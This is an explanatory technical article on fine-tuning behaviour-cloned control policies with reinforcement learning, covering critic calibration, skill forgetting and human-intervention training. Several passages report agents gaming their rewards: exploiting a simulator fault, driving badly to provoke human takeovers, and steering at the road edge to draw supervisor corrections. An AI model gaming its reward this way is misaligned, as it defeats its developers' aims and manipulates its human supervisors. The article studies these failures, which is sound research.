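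The change takes one line of code, but its benefit depends on what the recordings contain. In a maze where all the recordings followed one route, CQL's performance dropped and never recovered, while Cal-QL's did not drop. With varied recordings, the two performed about equally. Human demonstrations also tend to be narrow, but Yuan and colleagues found that Cal-QL's critic didn't help fine-tuning when they trained it only on successful demonstrations. Calibration can correct the scale of the values, but it doesn't supply examples of failure. For the robot-hand tasks, Nakamoto and colleagues had added attempts by a cloned policy to 25 human demonstrations, and those attempts presumably included failures.

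### Warming up without the old recordings

Cal-QL continues to train on the original recordings during fine-tuning. Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data*, examined what happens without them. They call a drop at the start "unlearning", whether or not the agent recovers, and they call damage so severe that recovery becomes nearly impossible "forgetting". In a simulated kitchen task, CQL and another offline method, implicit Q-learning, fell to a success rate of nearly 0 per cent and stayed there. Cal-QL also dropped, then recovered but struggled to get beyond its original level.

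Zhou and colleagues attribute this to a downward spiral in the critic's values. The agent's first new experiences include states and actions that the recordings don't cover, and a pessimistic critic gives these low values. TD learning then passes the low values back to the states that came before. Suppose the car is in a state that the critic correctly values at 80, earns a reward of 1, and reaches an unfamiliar state that the critic values at only 10. With a discount factor of 0.99, TD learning moves the correct value of 80 towards 1 + 0.99 × 10 = 10.9. If the algorithm is still pessimistic during fine-tuning, it keeps lowering the values of actions it has not seen. The policy loses its skill before the critic recovers.

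Wang and colleagues instead blame values that are too high. The two explanations are compatible because the policy responds to differences between values. It can abandon a good action when the critic undervalues that action or overvalues an alternative, and a single critic may make both errors in different states. The choice of remedy still depends on which error is responsible, since more pessimism reduces overestimates but makes underestimates worse.

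Zhou and colleagues' remedy is a warm-up in which the original policy acts unchanged for the first 5,000 steps while the algorithm stores its experience. Soft actor-critic then trains on this stored experience and on new experience, without pessimism. The critic's first updates therefore use states that a working policy reaches and rewards that it earns. In three environments, leaving out the warm-up made the results worse or much more variable. Collecting fresh experience also worked better than starting with the same amount of the old recordings, probably because fresh experience matches what the agent encounters next.

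The method also updates the critic and policy four times for each step in the environment, so that the critic's errors last for fewer steps. More updates require more computation and can cause overfitting, in which the critic fits its small store of experience too closely. Nakamoto and colleagues encountered this problem with 20 updates per step. Both groups countered it with several critics and layer normalisation, which keeps the signals inside the network within a stable range. With these additions, Cal-QL learned faster at 20 updates per step than at one.

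Warming up slightly delays learning, because the agent doesn't improve during those 5,000 steps. But it lets the developer discard the recordings, and Zhou and colleagues found that continuing to train on the recordings with an offline algorithm slows later learning. Even with the warm-up, their agents lost performance at first, though they recovered quickly. The method also needs a reasonable policy and critic to start from, and offline reinforcement learning often fails to produce these from successful demonstrations alone.

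### Limiting what the critic can change

Another approach is to accept that the critic will be wrong for a while and restrict how much influence it has. Yuan and colleagues freeze the clone and train a small second network, called a residual policy, whose output they add to the clone's action:

$$a = a_{\text{clone}} + a_{\text{residual}}, \qquad -b < a_{\text{residual}} < b$$

The bound $b$ applies to each part of the action. If it is 2 degrees for steering, even a critic that is completely wrong can move the wheel only 2 degrees from the clone's setting. The clone's weights never change, so it keeps everything it learned.

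Small errors can still ruin a precise task, so the agent also introduces the corrections gradually. At each step, it adds the residual with probability $\epsilon$ and otherwise uses the clone's action alone. The probability rises steadily from 0 to 1 over a chosen number of steps. The clone therefore still completes the task fairly often early in training, which gives the critic some successes to learn from.

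When precise object positions were available, this brought the clones to near-perfect success on the tasks tested. It also kept their motion smooth, whereas agents trained only by reinforcement learning tend to move jerkily. Both restrictions mattered, because a residual policy without them explored so wildly that it often failed to improve on the clone.

If the bound on the corrections is too small, the agent can't fix large mistakes and its final performance suffers. If the bound is too large, learning slows down. Introducing the corrections too quickly can make training fail completely, while introducing them very slowly is generally safe but requires more experience. The developer must also keep running the original network at every step, which is slow if that network is a diffusion policy.

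Jump-Start reinforcement learning instead divides control by time. The original policy controls the first part of each attempt, and a second policy, which starts as a copy and then learns, controls the rest. The learning policy controls only the last few steps at first, and takes over earlier as it improves. Wang and colleagues explain that an exploratory mistake near the beginning can spoil everything that follows, while one near the end affects little.

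The difficulty is deciding when to hand over more control. Wang and colleagues found that Jump-Start greatly reduced the drop, although it improved less than soft actor-critic did. However, the right handover schedule depended on the environment and the quality of the original policy, and finding it required trial runs in the real environment. In their example of a hospital's heating system, nobody could test different schedules while patients were in the building. Their Automatic Jump-Start uses a running estimate of performance to decide which policy to follow at each step, and they report that it does about as well as a tuned schedule.

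Other groups had mixed results with Jump-Start. It matched Zhou and colleagues' method on robot-hand tasks but did considerably worse on maze and kitchen tasks. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, it outperformed the clone in only about half the cases. Even when it succeeded, the agent had learned an essentially new policy and lost the clone's smooth, natural motion.

Haldar and colleagues let the policy change but add a cloning loss to its training. The weight on this loss is the share of sampled states in which the critic assigns a higher value to the clone's action than to the current policy's, so the restriction loosens as the policy improves. They tested this method on 14 tasks with a real robot arm, using one demonstration and an hour of further training per task. The average success rate was 90.1 per cent, compared with 36.1 per cent for the clone. A method with the same pre-training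 and the same kind of cloning loss, but a reward that kept changing during training, reached 14.6 per cent, so staying near the clone evidently didn't make up for a reward that was hard to learn from.

The most cautious option is to use an offline algorithm throughout. Wang and colleagues tested three, which mostly avoided the drop. But soft actor-critic, despite its large initial drops, performed far better than all three by the end in a couple of environments. A temporary drop may be acceptable in a simulator, where it wastes only computing time, but on a public road it could injure someone.

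### Extracting values from the clone

A clone's probabilities provide some information about which actions are good, if one assumes that demonstrators usually choose better actions more often. Dodeja, Biza and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You BC, Make Q-functions*, use this to build a critic for a policy that never had one. Their method, Q2RL, assumes that the probability of an action grows exponentially with its value:

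$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)/\tau}}{Z(s)}$$

Here $\tau$ sets how strongly the choice depends on value, and $Z(s)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives $Q(s,a) = \tau \log \pi(a \mid s) + \tau \log Z(s)$. To remove the unknown $Z(s)$, average both sides over the clone's actions. The left side becomes $V(s)$, the average return from the state. On the right, the average of $\log \pi(a \mid s)$ is $-H(s)$, where $H(s)$ is the entropy, a measure of how spread out the clone's choices are. Subtracting the averaged equation from the original one gives

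$$Q(s,a) = V(s) + \tau\big[\log \pi(a \mid s) + H(s)\big]$$

The clone supplies the probability and the entropy. To estimate $V(s)$, Dodeja and colleagues run the clone on the task 50 or 100 times in simulation and add up the rewards. The values therefore start on roughly the right scale, and estimating them doesn't require the original demonstrations.

With $\tau$ set to 1, an action with a tenth of another's probability gets a value 2.3 lower. These differences come entirely from how likely the clone is to take each action. If the human driver regularly braked late, late braking gets a high value, and the agent can learn that braking earlier is better only from later experience with the reward.

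Q2RL then keeps two critics. A frozen critic estimates the value of the clone's action, while a second critic, which continues to learn, estimates the value of the action proposed by a new policy. At every step, the agent takes the action with the higher estimate. The agent therefore follows the clone unless the new policy's action appears better, and updates to the learning critic cannot wrongly lower the estimates for the clone's actions.

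The table gives success rates in per cent after 300,000 steps of training without access to the demonstrations. WSRL is Zhou and colleagues' warm-start method. IBRL also chooses between a clone and a new policy, but it uses a single, randomly initialized critic.

| Task | Clone | Cal-QL | WSRL | IBRL | Q2RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 69 | 23 | 64 | 50 | 91 |
| Turning a pen | 90 | 93 | 98 | 95 | 93 |
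| Opening a door | 50 | 15 | 100 | 0 | 87 |

The kitchen data consisted of only 19 successful demonstrations, and Q2RL was the only fine-tuning method to improve on the clone. On three other tasks without access to the demonstrations, WSRL ended with no successes, although the clones succeeded in about 60 per cent of attempts. One would expect this weakness in a method that relies on offline reinforcement learning.

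WSRL earned the most reward on the door-opening task, but recordings showed that it had learned to exploit the simulator with movements that a real robot could not make. Q2RL, which stayed closer to the demonstrations, avoided this. Part of WSRL's advantage therefore came from a fault in the simulator rather than better learning.

Dodeja and colleagues also trained a real robot arm for up to 2.5 hours per task. Q2RL reached 100 per cent success at inserting a peg, and at assembling pipes it succeeded 3.75 times as often as the original clone. IBRL matched Q2RL on the peg task when it could also train on the demonstrations, but otherwise never succeeded. During IBRL's training on the peg task, the robot twice pressed so hard against the board that it shut down.

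In a further test, Q2RL performed much worse when the researchers used one critic to value both actions. It did about as well as before when they kept the two-critic comparison but gave the learning critic random initial weights. Using the frozen values to protect the clone's actions therefore seems to matter more than giving the learning critic good initial weights, although the researchers still prefer good initial weights for safety on real robots.

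Q2RL can have a lower final success rate than less restrictive methods. In a task of placing a square nut on a peg, it reached 81 per cent and IBRL reached 94 per cent when both had the demonstrations. Dodeja and colleagues also add a cloning loss to keep movements smooth, and they acknowledge that this loss can prevent perfect success. Q2RL also needs a clone that provides its probabilities and entropy, which diffusion policies don't provide by default.

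### When the clone leaves out useful actions

Even a perfect critic can't reinforce an action that the agent never tries. Wagenmaker and colleagues show that behavioural cloning can create this problem by copying a limited set of recordings too closely. This can prevent fine-tuning from improving a policy or recovering what the demonstrator could do, although it doesn't cause a drop by itself.

Suppose a driver who meets a blocked lane usually waits but reverses out one time in ten. If the recordings include ten such situations, there is a 35 per cent chance that none shows the driver reversing ($0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$). In that case, a clone that matches the recorded frequencies would never reverse. If the lane stayed blocked, the clone would wait forever and never learn from the reward that reversing works.

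Wagenmaker and colleagues define coverage by comparing the clone's probabilities with those of the demonstrator, $\pi^{\beta}$. A policy covers the demonstrator's actions with parameter $c > 0$ if, in every state and for every action,

$$\pi(a \mid s) \ge c\,\pi^{\beta}(a \mid s)$$

If $c$ is 0.01, the agent may need 100 times as many attempts as the demonstrator to produce a particular useful action. If no positive $c$ satisfies the condition, the clone never takes some of the demonstrator's actions.

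In some tasks with few demonstrations, at least half of the possible sets of demonstrations provably produce a clone that omits actions needed to match the demonstrator. The guaranteed shortfall is small, about 0.001 with 50 demonstrations on a scale where each step earns at most 1. But there are also tasks in which experience gathered by the clone, however much, can leave the final policy at least 0.5 below the best possible return. These results concern learning from the clone's own actions. Algorithms that add random exploration can try other actions, but they risk the early failures described above.

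The proposed remedy, posterior behavioural cloning, changes the first stage of training. It treats the recordings as incomplete evidence about the demonstrator and spreads probability over more actions where there are few recordings. A simple way to do this is to add 1 to the count of every action before calculating the frequencies. In the blocked lane, with ten recorded waits and no reversals, the probability of reversing becomes 1/12, or about 8 per cent. Where there are thousands of recordings, adding 1 changes almost nothing, so the policy still follows the driver closely.

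Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that their version covers the demonstrator's actions without making the policy perform worse than an ordinary clone before fine-tuning. It also made later reward training more effective in their experiments with simulated and real robots. But the developer has to apply it while training on the demonstrations, so an existing clone would need retraining, which requires access to those demonstrations.

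## Why are skills lost in situations the agent no longer meets?

An accurate critic doesn't prevent every loss of skill. Suppose every route in the simulator starts in a car park and later joins a motorway. The clone drives well on the motorway but scrapes the pillars in the car park, and each scrape ends the drive. Early in fine-tuning, the car therefore practises only in the car park. The updates that teach it to avoid pillars also change weights it uses on the motorway, and it gets no motorway practice to correct the damage. By the time it can leave the car park, it may no longer be able to merge with traffic.

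*Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024) calls this loss the forgetting of pre-trained capabilities. The paper divides a task into near states, which the agent reaches easily from the start, and far states, which it reaches only by getting through the near ones. The loss is an optimisation failure because the agent needs the lost skill to earn reward later in the same task.

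Two situations can cause this loss. In a state coverage gap, the policy has learned the far states but not the near ones, as when the recordings contain only motorway driving. In an imperfect cloning gap, the demonstrator could do the whole task but the clone is slightly worse. The clone's errors compound, so it seldom reaches the far states, and its behaviour there gets worse while training corrects its behaviour in the near ones.

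### How one update can damage another skill

An agent loses these skills because its network uses the same weights in many situations. Wołczyk and colleagues show this with a policy that has only two weights, $w$ and $b$. An agent walks right along a line to fetch an apple, then left to carry it home. It observes $o = -c$ on the way out and $o = c$ on the way back, and it moves right with probability $\sigma(wo + b)$, where $\sigma$ converts any number into one between 0 and 1.

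The researchers first train the agent on the return trip alone. It can learn to walk left by making $b$ strongly negative, but $b$ has the same effect on both trips. To learn the outward trip, the agent then has to raise $b$, which makes it less likely to walk left on the way home. If it relies on $w$ instead, it can act differently on each trip because the observation changes sign. A small $c$ makes the agent tend to rely on $b$, and in the experiments it led to more forgetting. Forgetting also increased with the distance to the apple, because the agent was less likely to reach the return trip early in training.

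A second example has two states and one weight, $\theta$, which controls behaviour in both. In the first state, the agent moves to the second with probability $\theta$ and earns 1 point, or stays and earns nothing. In the second state, it stays with probability $2|\theta - 0.5|$ and earns 1 point, or goes back and loses 1 point. The discount factor is 0.9. The best policy has $\theta = 1$. With it, the agent moves to the second state at once and stays there, for a return of 10.

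Pre-training in the second state alone can produce $\theta = 0$. That policy never leaves the second state, which is ideal, but it never leaves the first state either. Fine-tuning then starts the agent in the first state and raises $\theta$. For values up to 0.5, the return works out as

$$V(\theta) = \frac{10\,(\theta - 1.8\,\theta^2)}{0.1 + 2.7\,\theta}$$

The return rises from 0 to 2.22 at $\theta = 1/9$ and then falls. At the peak, the agent leaves the second state 22 per cent of the time, which it never did before fine-tuning. Training by small steps stops there because a small change in either direction lowers the return. The calculation involves no critic or random sampling, so the shared weight is enough to cause the failure.

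For the imperfect cloning gap, Wołczyk and colleagues change the rewards and the formula for staying. Staying in the first state now earns 0.99 points, almost as much as staying in the second. The best policy still has $\theta = 1$ and a return of 10, but if copying leaves $\theta$ at 0.95, an error of 0.05, training lowers it to 0.08. The agent then takes 12.5 steps on average to leave the first state, while the best policy leaves at once. The agent's return is still 9.93, so losing the skill of moving on barely lowers the total.

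### Four ways to retain skills

Wołczyk and colleagues tested four methods for preventing forgetting, most of them from research on networks that learn a series of tasks. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalises changes to individual weights. If $\theta_i^*$ is a weight before fine-tuning and $\theta_i$ is its current value, the penalty is

$$L_{\text{EWC}} = \sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2$$

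where $F_i$ estimates how much the old policy's action probabilities depend on that weight. Weights that matter little to the old policy can change freely.

Cloning replay penalises changes in behaviour instead. The developer keeps a set $B$ of states from pre-training, and the penalty measures how far the current policy $\pi$ has moved from the old policy $\pi^*$ in those states:

$$L_{\text{replay}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim B}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi^*(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid s)\big)\big]$$

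Here KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure that a KL penalty uses.

Kickstarting uses the same formula but averages over the states that the agent visits during fine-tuning. It is therefore a KL penalty towards the reference policy and needs no old data. In the car park, kickstarting would keep the car parking the way the clone does, while cloning replay would keep training it on motorway driving.

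The fourth method, episodic memory, keeps old transitions (a state, an action, its reward and the next state) alongside new experience in the agent's training data. It suits algorithms that can learn from stored experience, such as soft actor-critic, but is hard to use with on-policy algorithms, which learn only from what the current policy has just done.

### NetHack: a clone that seldom leaves the first level

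NetHack is a dungeon game that generates new levels for every game, so a player needs general skills such as fighting, finding food and searching mazes. The researchers started with an existing policy trained by behavioural cloning on 115 billion transitions from AutoAscend, a program that plays by hand-written rules. The clone scored about 5,000 points but rarely left the first level, whereas AutoAscend regularly went deeper. The first level therefore served as the near states, and the deeper levels as the far states.

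Fine-tuning used an on-policy algorithm, and the reward was the increase in the game's score. Wołczyk and colleagues then had each agent play 1,000 games from the end of each training run:

| Agent | Average score |
|---|---|
| Clone before fine-tuning | 5,218 |
| Training from scratch | 776 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 647 |
| Fine-tuning with EWC | 3,976 |
| Fine-tuning with cloning replay | 7,610 |
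| Fine-tuning with kickstarting | 10,588 |

With plain fine-tuning, the clone lost almost nine-tenths of its score and ended up slightly worse than an agent trained without demonstrations. This is unlikely to be because the critic, the part of the network that estimates returns, was untrained. The researchers had trained it for 500 million steps, with everything else frozen, before the policy began to change.

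An agent's total score can't show whether it has lost its skill on level 4 or just dies before getting there. To test this skill directly, one NetHack experiment started agents from 200 games saved when the AutoAscend bot first reached level 4. Cloning replay and kickstarting consistently improved performance on that level compared with plain fine-tuning, and EWC did so for a while.

The score is an imperfect measure of how well an agent plays, because expert players can win NetHack with a low score. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026), a paper on language agents, prefers a measure of progress derived from human games. But the kickstarted agent also explored deeper, collected more gold and survived longer than the others, so its higher score probably reflects better play.

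### Two tasks with an unfamiliar beginning

The other two experiments tested the state coverage gap. In both, the researchers chose which part of the task the agent would learn in advance, and taught it that part with reward instead of demonstrations.

Montezuma's Revenge is an Atari game in which the player collects keys and treasure across a series of dangerous rooms. The researchers trained an agent on Room 7 and the rooms after it, then fine-tuned it on the whole game from Room 1. During fine-tuning, they regularly placed it in Room 7 to see whether it could still collect something there or leave by a new exit. With plain fine-tuning, its success rate dropped considerably while it learned the earlier rooms. The rate began to recover after about 20 million steps, when the agent started reaching Room 7 by itself, but never returned to its original level. With cloning replay or EWC, success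 in Room 7 stayed stable. Cloning replay also gave a higher final return than plain fine-tuning. With EWC, the agent learned faster at first, but its return levelled off lower.

In the third task, RoboticSequence, a simulated robot arm has to hammer in a nail, push an object to a target, pull a bolt out of a wall and push an object around a wall, all in one attempt. The agent had already learned to complete the last two stages with 100 per cent success. When fine-tuned with cloning replay, it completed all four stages in 80 per cent of attempts. Episodic memory came second and EWC third, while plain fine-tuning performed almost the same as training from scratch.

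Within 100,000 steps, the agent's success at pushing an object around the wall had dropped to zero, although the network still gave high probability to some of the correct actions. When the agent later relearned the stage, it gave the original actions lower probabilities than before, so it had apparently found a different solution. The network had a separate output layer for each stage, which suggests that the interference arose in the layers the stages shared.

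The most convincing evidence for this explanation comes from changing the order of the stages. When the two familiar stages came first, the agent kept practising them and did not forget how to do them. Plain fine-tuning then did as well as the retention methods, or slightly better. The skills and the kind of network were the same in both orders, so whether the agent forgot depended on whether it needed its old skills at the start.

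The researchers also varied the number of unfamiliar stages before the familiar ones. They measured how much faster the agent mastered a familiar stage than an untrained agent did, on a scale where 0 means no benefit and 1 is the maximum. For pushing around the wall, plain fine-tuning scored 0.18 after one unfamiliar stage and 0 after four, while cloning replay scored 0.93 and 0.97. Cloning replay preserved most of the benefit with only 100 stored samples, though the drop at the start was larger.

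### Why kickstarting wins in one game and fails elsewhere

In NetHack, the clone plays fairly well on the first level and on deeper ones, so penalizing the agent for deviating from the clone gives it sensible guidance wherever it goes. As the agent survives longer, it visits deeper levels, and the penalty starts to protect its skills there too.

In Montezuma's Revenge and RoboticSequence, the old policy was not trained in the near states. In RoboticSequence, kickstarting penalises the robot for departing from the actions of a policy that never learned to hammer, which interferes with learning the first stage. The robot then doesn't reach the later stages, where the old policy would be useful. Wołczyk and colleagues report that kickstarting failed completely in this setting. Cloning replay avoids the problem because it constrains behaviour only in states from pre-training.

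The size of kickstarting's lead in NetHack is harder to interpret because its penalty faded during training, while the penalty for cloning replay stayed constant. Some of the lead may come from the kickstarted agent having more freedom later in training, rather than from the choice of states.

### A skill that pays off too late

NetHack contains a side branch called Sokoban, where the player pushes boulders into pits to clear a path. Solving these puzzles brings no immediate reward but gives access to equipment that helps greatly in the rest of the game. AutoAscend can solve them, so the clone had seen examples.

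When the researchers placed agents at the start of a Sokoban level, the plain fine-tuned agent had lost the skill. They attribute this to its preference for strategies that earn points sooner. Kickstarting also had trouble preserving the skill, because the agent visited no Sokoban levels early in training, so the penalty never applied there. Cloning replay preserved it better by training the agent on AutoAscend's solutions throughout fine-tuning.

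The later benefit failed to protect the skill because an agent learns from a delayed reward only if it survives to collect it. The plain fine-tuned agent hardly ever left the first level, so its experience contained no games in which solving Sokoban led to a higher score. During training, the delayed reward therefore had the same effect as no reward. Discounting wasn't the cause, since the discount factor was 0.999999 and a reward 35,000 steps away, about the length of a whole game for the better agents, still kept 97 per cent of its value.

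The result of comparing returns, as the first section proposed, can therefore depend on how well the agent plays. Solving Sokoban leads to a higher score for a strong player, so losing the skill is an optimisation failure. If the agent will die soon anyway, solving it makes no difference, and the loss looks like reward silence. A developer should compare returns using a player good enough to benefit from the equipment.

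The experiment doesn't show how much losing the skill lowered the score, because even an agent that had kept the skill almost never got to use it. In complete games, the average Sokoban result was 0.04 for the kickstarted agent and 0.00 for all the others, including the one with cloning replay.

### Clones of people

None of these three experiments tested a clone of a person, because AutoAscend is a program and the policies in the other two had learned from reward. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022) had already produced similar evidence with an agent that imitated human players. It trained a network on about 70,000 hours of online videos of people playing Minecraft, a game of gathering materials and making tools. It then used reward to teach the agent to make a diamond pickaxe, with points for each item along the way.

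With a KL penalty towards the cloned policy, the agent made an iron pickaxe in over 80 per cent of games and a diamond one in 2.5 per cent. Without the penalty, progress stalled after 100,000 games and the agent obtained only early items such as logs, planks and crafting tables. The researchers attributed this to the agent losing the ability to make later tools while it was learning to chop wood. They inferred this from where progress stopped, rather than testing the later skills separately as Wołczyk and colleagues did.

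The penalty didn't preserve every skill. *GROOT* (2023), a later Minecraft project, found that the reward-trained agent had lost most abilities unrelated to mining diamonds. It began by looking for trees wherever the researchers placed it. Those other abilities earned no points at any stage, so the lack of reward fits this loss better than the near and far account does.

A newer experiment shows that a cloning loss can itself cause forgetting if it uses the wrong data. In *Freeze, Don't Clone*, Islam, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned agents after discarding the original recordings. Their agents combine a cloned policy, which proposes actions, with a critic that helps to choose among them or improve them. Many such methods keep applying the cloning loss during fine-tuning, but without the recordings, the policy can only copy the agent's own recent actions. It then adapts to what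 the agent currently does and forgets everything else.

Freezing the cloned policy prevented this collapse. In a task with two cubes, agents succeeded in 85 per cent of attempts if cloning stopped immediately and 40 per cent if it continued throughout. In a task in which a four-legged robot moves a ball, the figures were 71 and 19 per cent. Making the cloning loss ten times weaker or stronger didn't help. Islam and colleagues saw the same collapse, and the same benefit from freezing, with 300 demonstrations by six human operators. But freezing worked only when the cloned policy could represent several different good actions in one state. A simpler policy, which spreads its choices around a single action, failed whether or not it was frozen.

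### Do large robot policies forget less?

The networks in Wołczyk and colleagues' experiments all had fewer than a billion parameters, and the NetHack network had about 33 million. Among the small networks used for the robot task, they found no clear relation between size and forgetting. Recent results differ for vision-language-action models, which are large robot policies built on networks already trained on images and text.

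In *Simple Recipe Works*, Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned such models on a series of tasks by reinforcement learning, without letting them revisit earlier tasks. In the main set of tasks, which involved moving objects in different spatial arrangements, plain fine-tuning raised average success from 57 to 81 per cent, and success on earlier tasks fell by only 0.3 percentage points on average. Adding EWC reduced the final average to 66 per cent because it made new tasks harder to learn.

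This result depended on a large model, an on-policy algorithm, and low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a much smaller set of additions to them. Success on earlier tasks fell by 41 points when the researchers trained all the weights instead, and by 79 points when they replaced reinforcement learning with imitation of demonstrations. A network with 12 million parameters ended with an average success rate of 13 per cent.

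Hu and colleagues offer a reason for each condition. On-policy updates adjust the probabilities of actions the policy already takes, so its behaviour changes gradually. LoRA prevents a few layers from changing drastically. In a large network, an update for one task mostly affects weights that matter little for other tasks. On their measure of interference between tasks, the large model scored 0.02 and the small one 0.16. The NetHack and Montezuma agents also learned on-policy and forgot a great deal, which supports the finding that on-policy training alone isn't enough to prevent forgetting.

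These results limit how widely the near and far account applies, but they don't contradict it. The situation was also easier in one respect, because the model could already do each new task more than half the time on average, so it practised whole tasks from the beginning. None of the tasks had a long unfamiliar opening that kept the agent from reaching the parts it knew. A fairer test would train a large model on something like RoboticSequence.

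Size alone doesn't prevent forgetting. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) trained two large models by imitation only. Without replay, their success on earlier tasks fell by about 70 to 75 percentage points in one set of tasks. Replaying a fifth of the old data nearly eliminated the drop. Even after a large drop, a little further training restored the old skills, which suggests that much of the knowledge was still in the network.

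Freezing most of the weights isn't always enough either. *Do Embodied Agents Dream of Pixelated Sheep* (2023) fine-tuned the imitation-trained Minecraft agent by training only small added modules and the part that estimates returns, and still found a KL penalty important.

In large models, retention may be more useful for saving time than for preventing collapse. Poyarkov, Staroverov and Panov (2026), in *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning*, compared two penalties on a large robot policy trained with LoRA. After a million steps, success in unfamiliar conditions was 77 per cent with a kickstarting-type penalty, 74 per cent with cloning on the demonstrations, and 64 per cent with plain reinforcement learning. Plain reinforcement learning reached 77 per cent after two million steps. Most of these figures come from two training runs and some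 from only one, so the difference between the two penalties may be due to chance.

### Retaining the wrong things

Retention methods also preserve the mistakes a clone copied from its demonstrator. Wołczyk and colleagues acknowledge that retention can stop a poor policy from improving, and that in some environments it is hard to identify the states in which the old behaviour should be preserved. Gradually reducing the penalty lets the agent correct these mistakes, but it also removes protection from any skill the agent hasn't yet begun to use.

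A developer also has to choose between protecting the old policy and continuing to train on the old recordings. Li, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, propose protecting the policy if it earns more than the average recording and reusing the recordings if it earns less. They tested this rule in 63 combinations of task, data and pre-training method, a third of which used behavioural cloning. It predicted the better approach in 45 of them and the opposite of what happened in 3. It worked best when either the policy or the recordings were clearly better. When the two were about equal, the rule predicted that the choice would make little difference, which was correct in only 2 of 8 cases.

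## What happened when reward was added to human interventions from the start?

A person can also correct an agent while it learns, instead of recording demonstrations beforehand. A developer can then train one critic on both the corrections and the reward. Peng and colleagues tried this with a method they had designed to work without a reward, and their agents reached the destination less often with the reward than without it. The researchers suggested that the reward might not match human preference, but their measurements give that explanation little support.

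### How Proxy Value Propagation works

Peng and colleagues presented the method, Proxy Value Propagation (PVP), at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2023. The supervisor intervenes by holding down a button. The simulator then carries out the supervisor's action, $a_h$, while the computer also records the action the agent would have taken, $a_n$. The computer stores these steps in the human buffer, $B_h$, and the steps that the agent drives by itself in the novice buffer, $B_n$.

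Suppose the car is drifting towards the kerb on its right and the agent is about to drive straight on. The supervisor takes over and steers left. In that state, PVP trains the critic to give steering left a value of +1 and driving straight on a value of −1. The loss is the squared distance from these labels, averaged over the human buffer:

$$J_{\text{PV}} = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a_n,a_h)\sim B_h}\Big[\big(Q(s,a_h)-1\big)^2 + \big(Q(s,a_n)+1\big)^2\Big]$$

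The labels cover only the moments when the person had control. To spread them to the rest of the drive, PVP adds TD learning with the reward removed:

$$J_{\text{TD}} = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a,s')\sim B_h\cup B_n}\Big[\big(Q(s,a)-\gamma\max_{a'}\hat Q(s',a')\big)^2\Big]$$

Here $\hat Q$ is a copy of the critic that changes more slowly, which keeps training stable. The critic minimises the sum of the two losses.

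Without a reward, the value of an unlabelled step is the discounted value of the next one. The discount factor is 0.99, so a label of +1 counts for 0.90 ten steps earlier and 0.37 a hundred steps (ten seconds of driving) earlier. An action therefore gets a high value if it soon leads to a state where the agent can copy what the person did. When Peng and colleagues switched off the TD loss, which spreads value back to earlier steps, the success rate in MetaDrive fell from 0.857 to 0.220.

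Each training batch takes half its data from each buffer, because interventions become rare as the agent improves and the data from its own driving would otherwise far outnumber them. For example, an agent would sometimes fail to pull away at the start of a drive, even though the person had shown it how several times, because pulling away takes only a moment and leaves few examples in the data. In CARLA, another driving simulator, the success rate fell from 0.73 to 0.33 without the equal split.

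The fixed labels also keep the critic's values small. Expanding the squares in the first loss gives

$$Q(s,a_n)^2 + Q(s,a_h)^2 + 2 + 2\big[Q(s,a_n)-Q(s,a_h)\big]$$

The last term widens the gap between the two actions, much as conservative Q-learning does, and the squared terms stop the values from growing without limit. Peng and colleagues also trained an agent with only the last term. Its values became much larger, the critic no longer clearly separated the human's actions from the agent's, and its success rate in CARLA was only 0.27. So the size of the values mattered even without a reward.

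### Paying the agent for takeovers

If the labels were turned into rewards, with +1 for the human's action and −1 for the action it replaced, only the +1 could be used. TD learning needs to know which state follows an action, and nobody knows which state would have followed the overruled action. Trying that action to find out could be dangerous.

In a preliminary experiment, Peng and colleagues found that paying +1 for human-controlled steps taught the agent to provoke takeovers. It behaved badly all the time so that the person would keep driving, and it learned nothing useful however much the person helped. They give no figures for this experiment, but the result is what the incentives predict. If every human-controlled step pays 1 and every other step pays 0, a permanent takeover is worth

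$$\frac{1}{1-0.99} = 100$$

and perfect driving without help is worth 0. This is reward conflict, even though the reward comes from human corrections.

PVP attaches the +1 to an action instead of to being under human control. The agent can get the high value by steering left itself, and the action that prompted the takeover gets −1. An earlier method suggests that lowering the value of overruled actions isn't always enough, however. Li, Peng and Zhou (2022), in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, introduced HACO, the predecessor of PVP. HACO also raises the value of the human's action and lowers the value of the overruled one, but it has no fixed labels. It adds a cost at the first step of each takeover:

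$$C(s,a_n) = 1-\frac{a_n^{\top}a_h}{\lVert a_n\rVert\,\lVert a_h\rVert}$$

The cost is 0 if the two actions point in the same direction (say, both steer left and brake in the same proportions) and 2 if they point in opposite directions. A second critic estimates the total expected future cost, and the policy is trained to keep that total low.

When Li, Peng and Zhou removed this cost, the agent drove straight at the edge of the road. During training, this had made the supervisor take over and provide high-value actions. In tests, with no supervisor, the car left the road every time. They also tried a flat cost of 1 for every takeover, and the agent stayed parked at its starting point. They blame human reaction time, since a person may intervene after the agent has already begun to correct itself, and a flat cost then punishes the correction. The cosine formula gives a small cost in such cases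 because the agent's action already resembles the person's. They ran each variant only once, but a complete failure in one run is more convincing than a small difference would be.

### How well PVP worked without a reward

In MetaDrive, PVP agents reached their destination in 86 per cent of test episodes after 40,000 steps of training, which took about an hour. A person controlled 14,600 of those steps. Soft actor-critic, trained on the native reward, needed a million steps to reach 82 per cent. It crashed about 2,760 times during training, compared with 77 for PVP. In a driving task built on the video game Grand Theft Auto V, PVP needed 16 minutes and 1,200 human-controlled steps.

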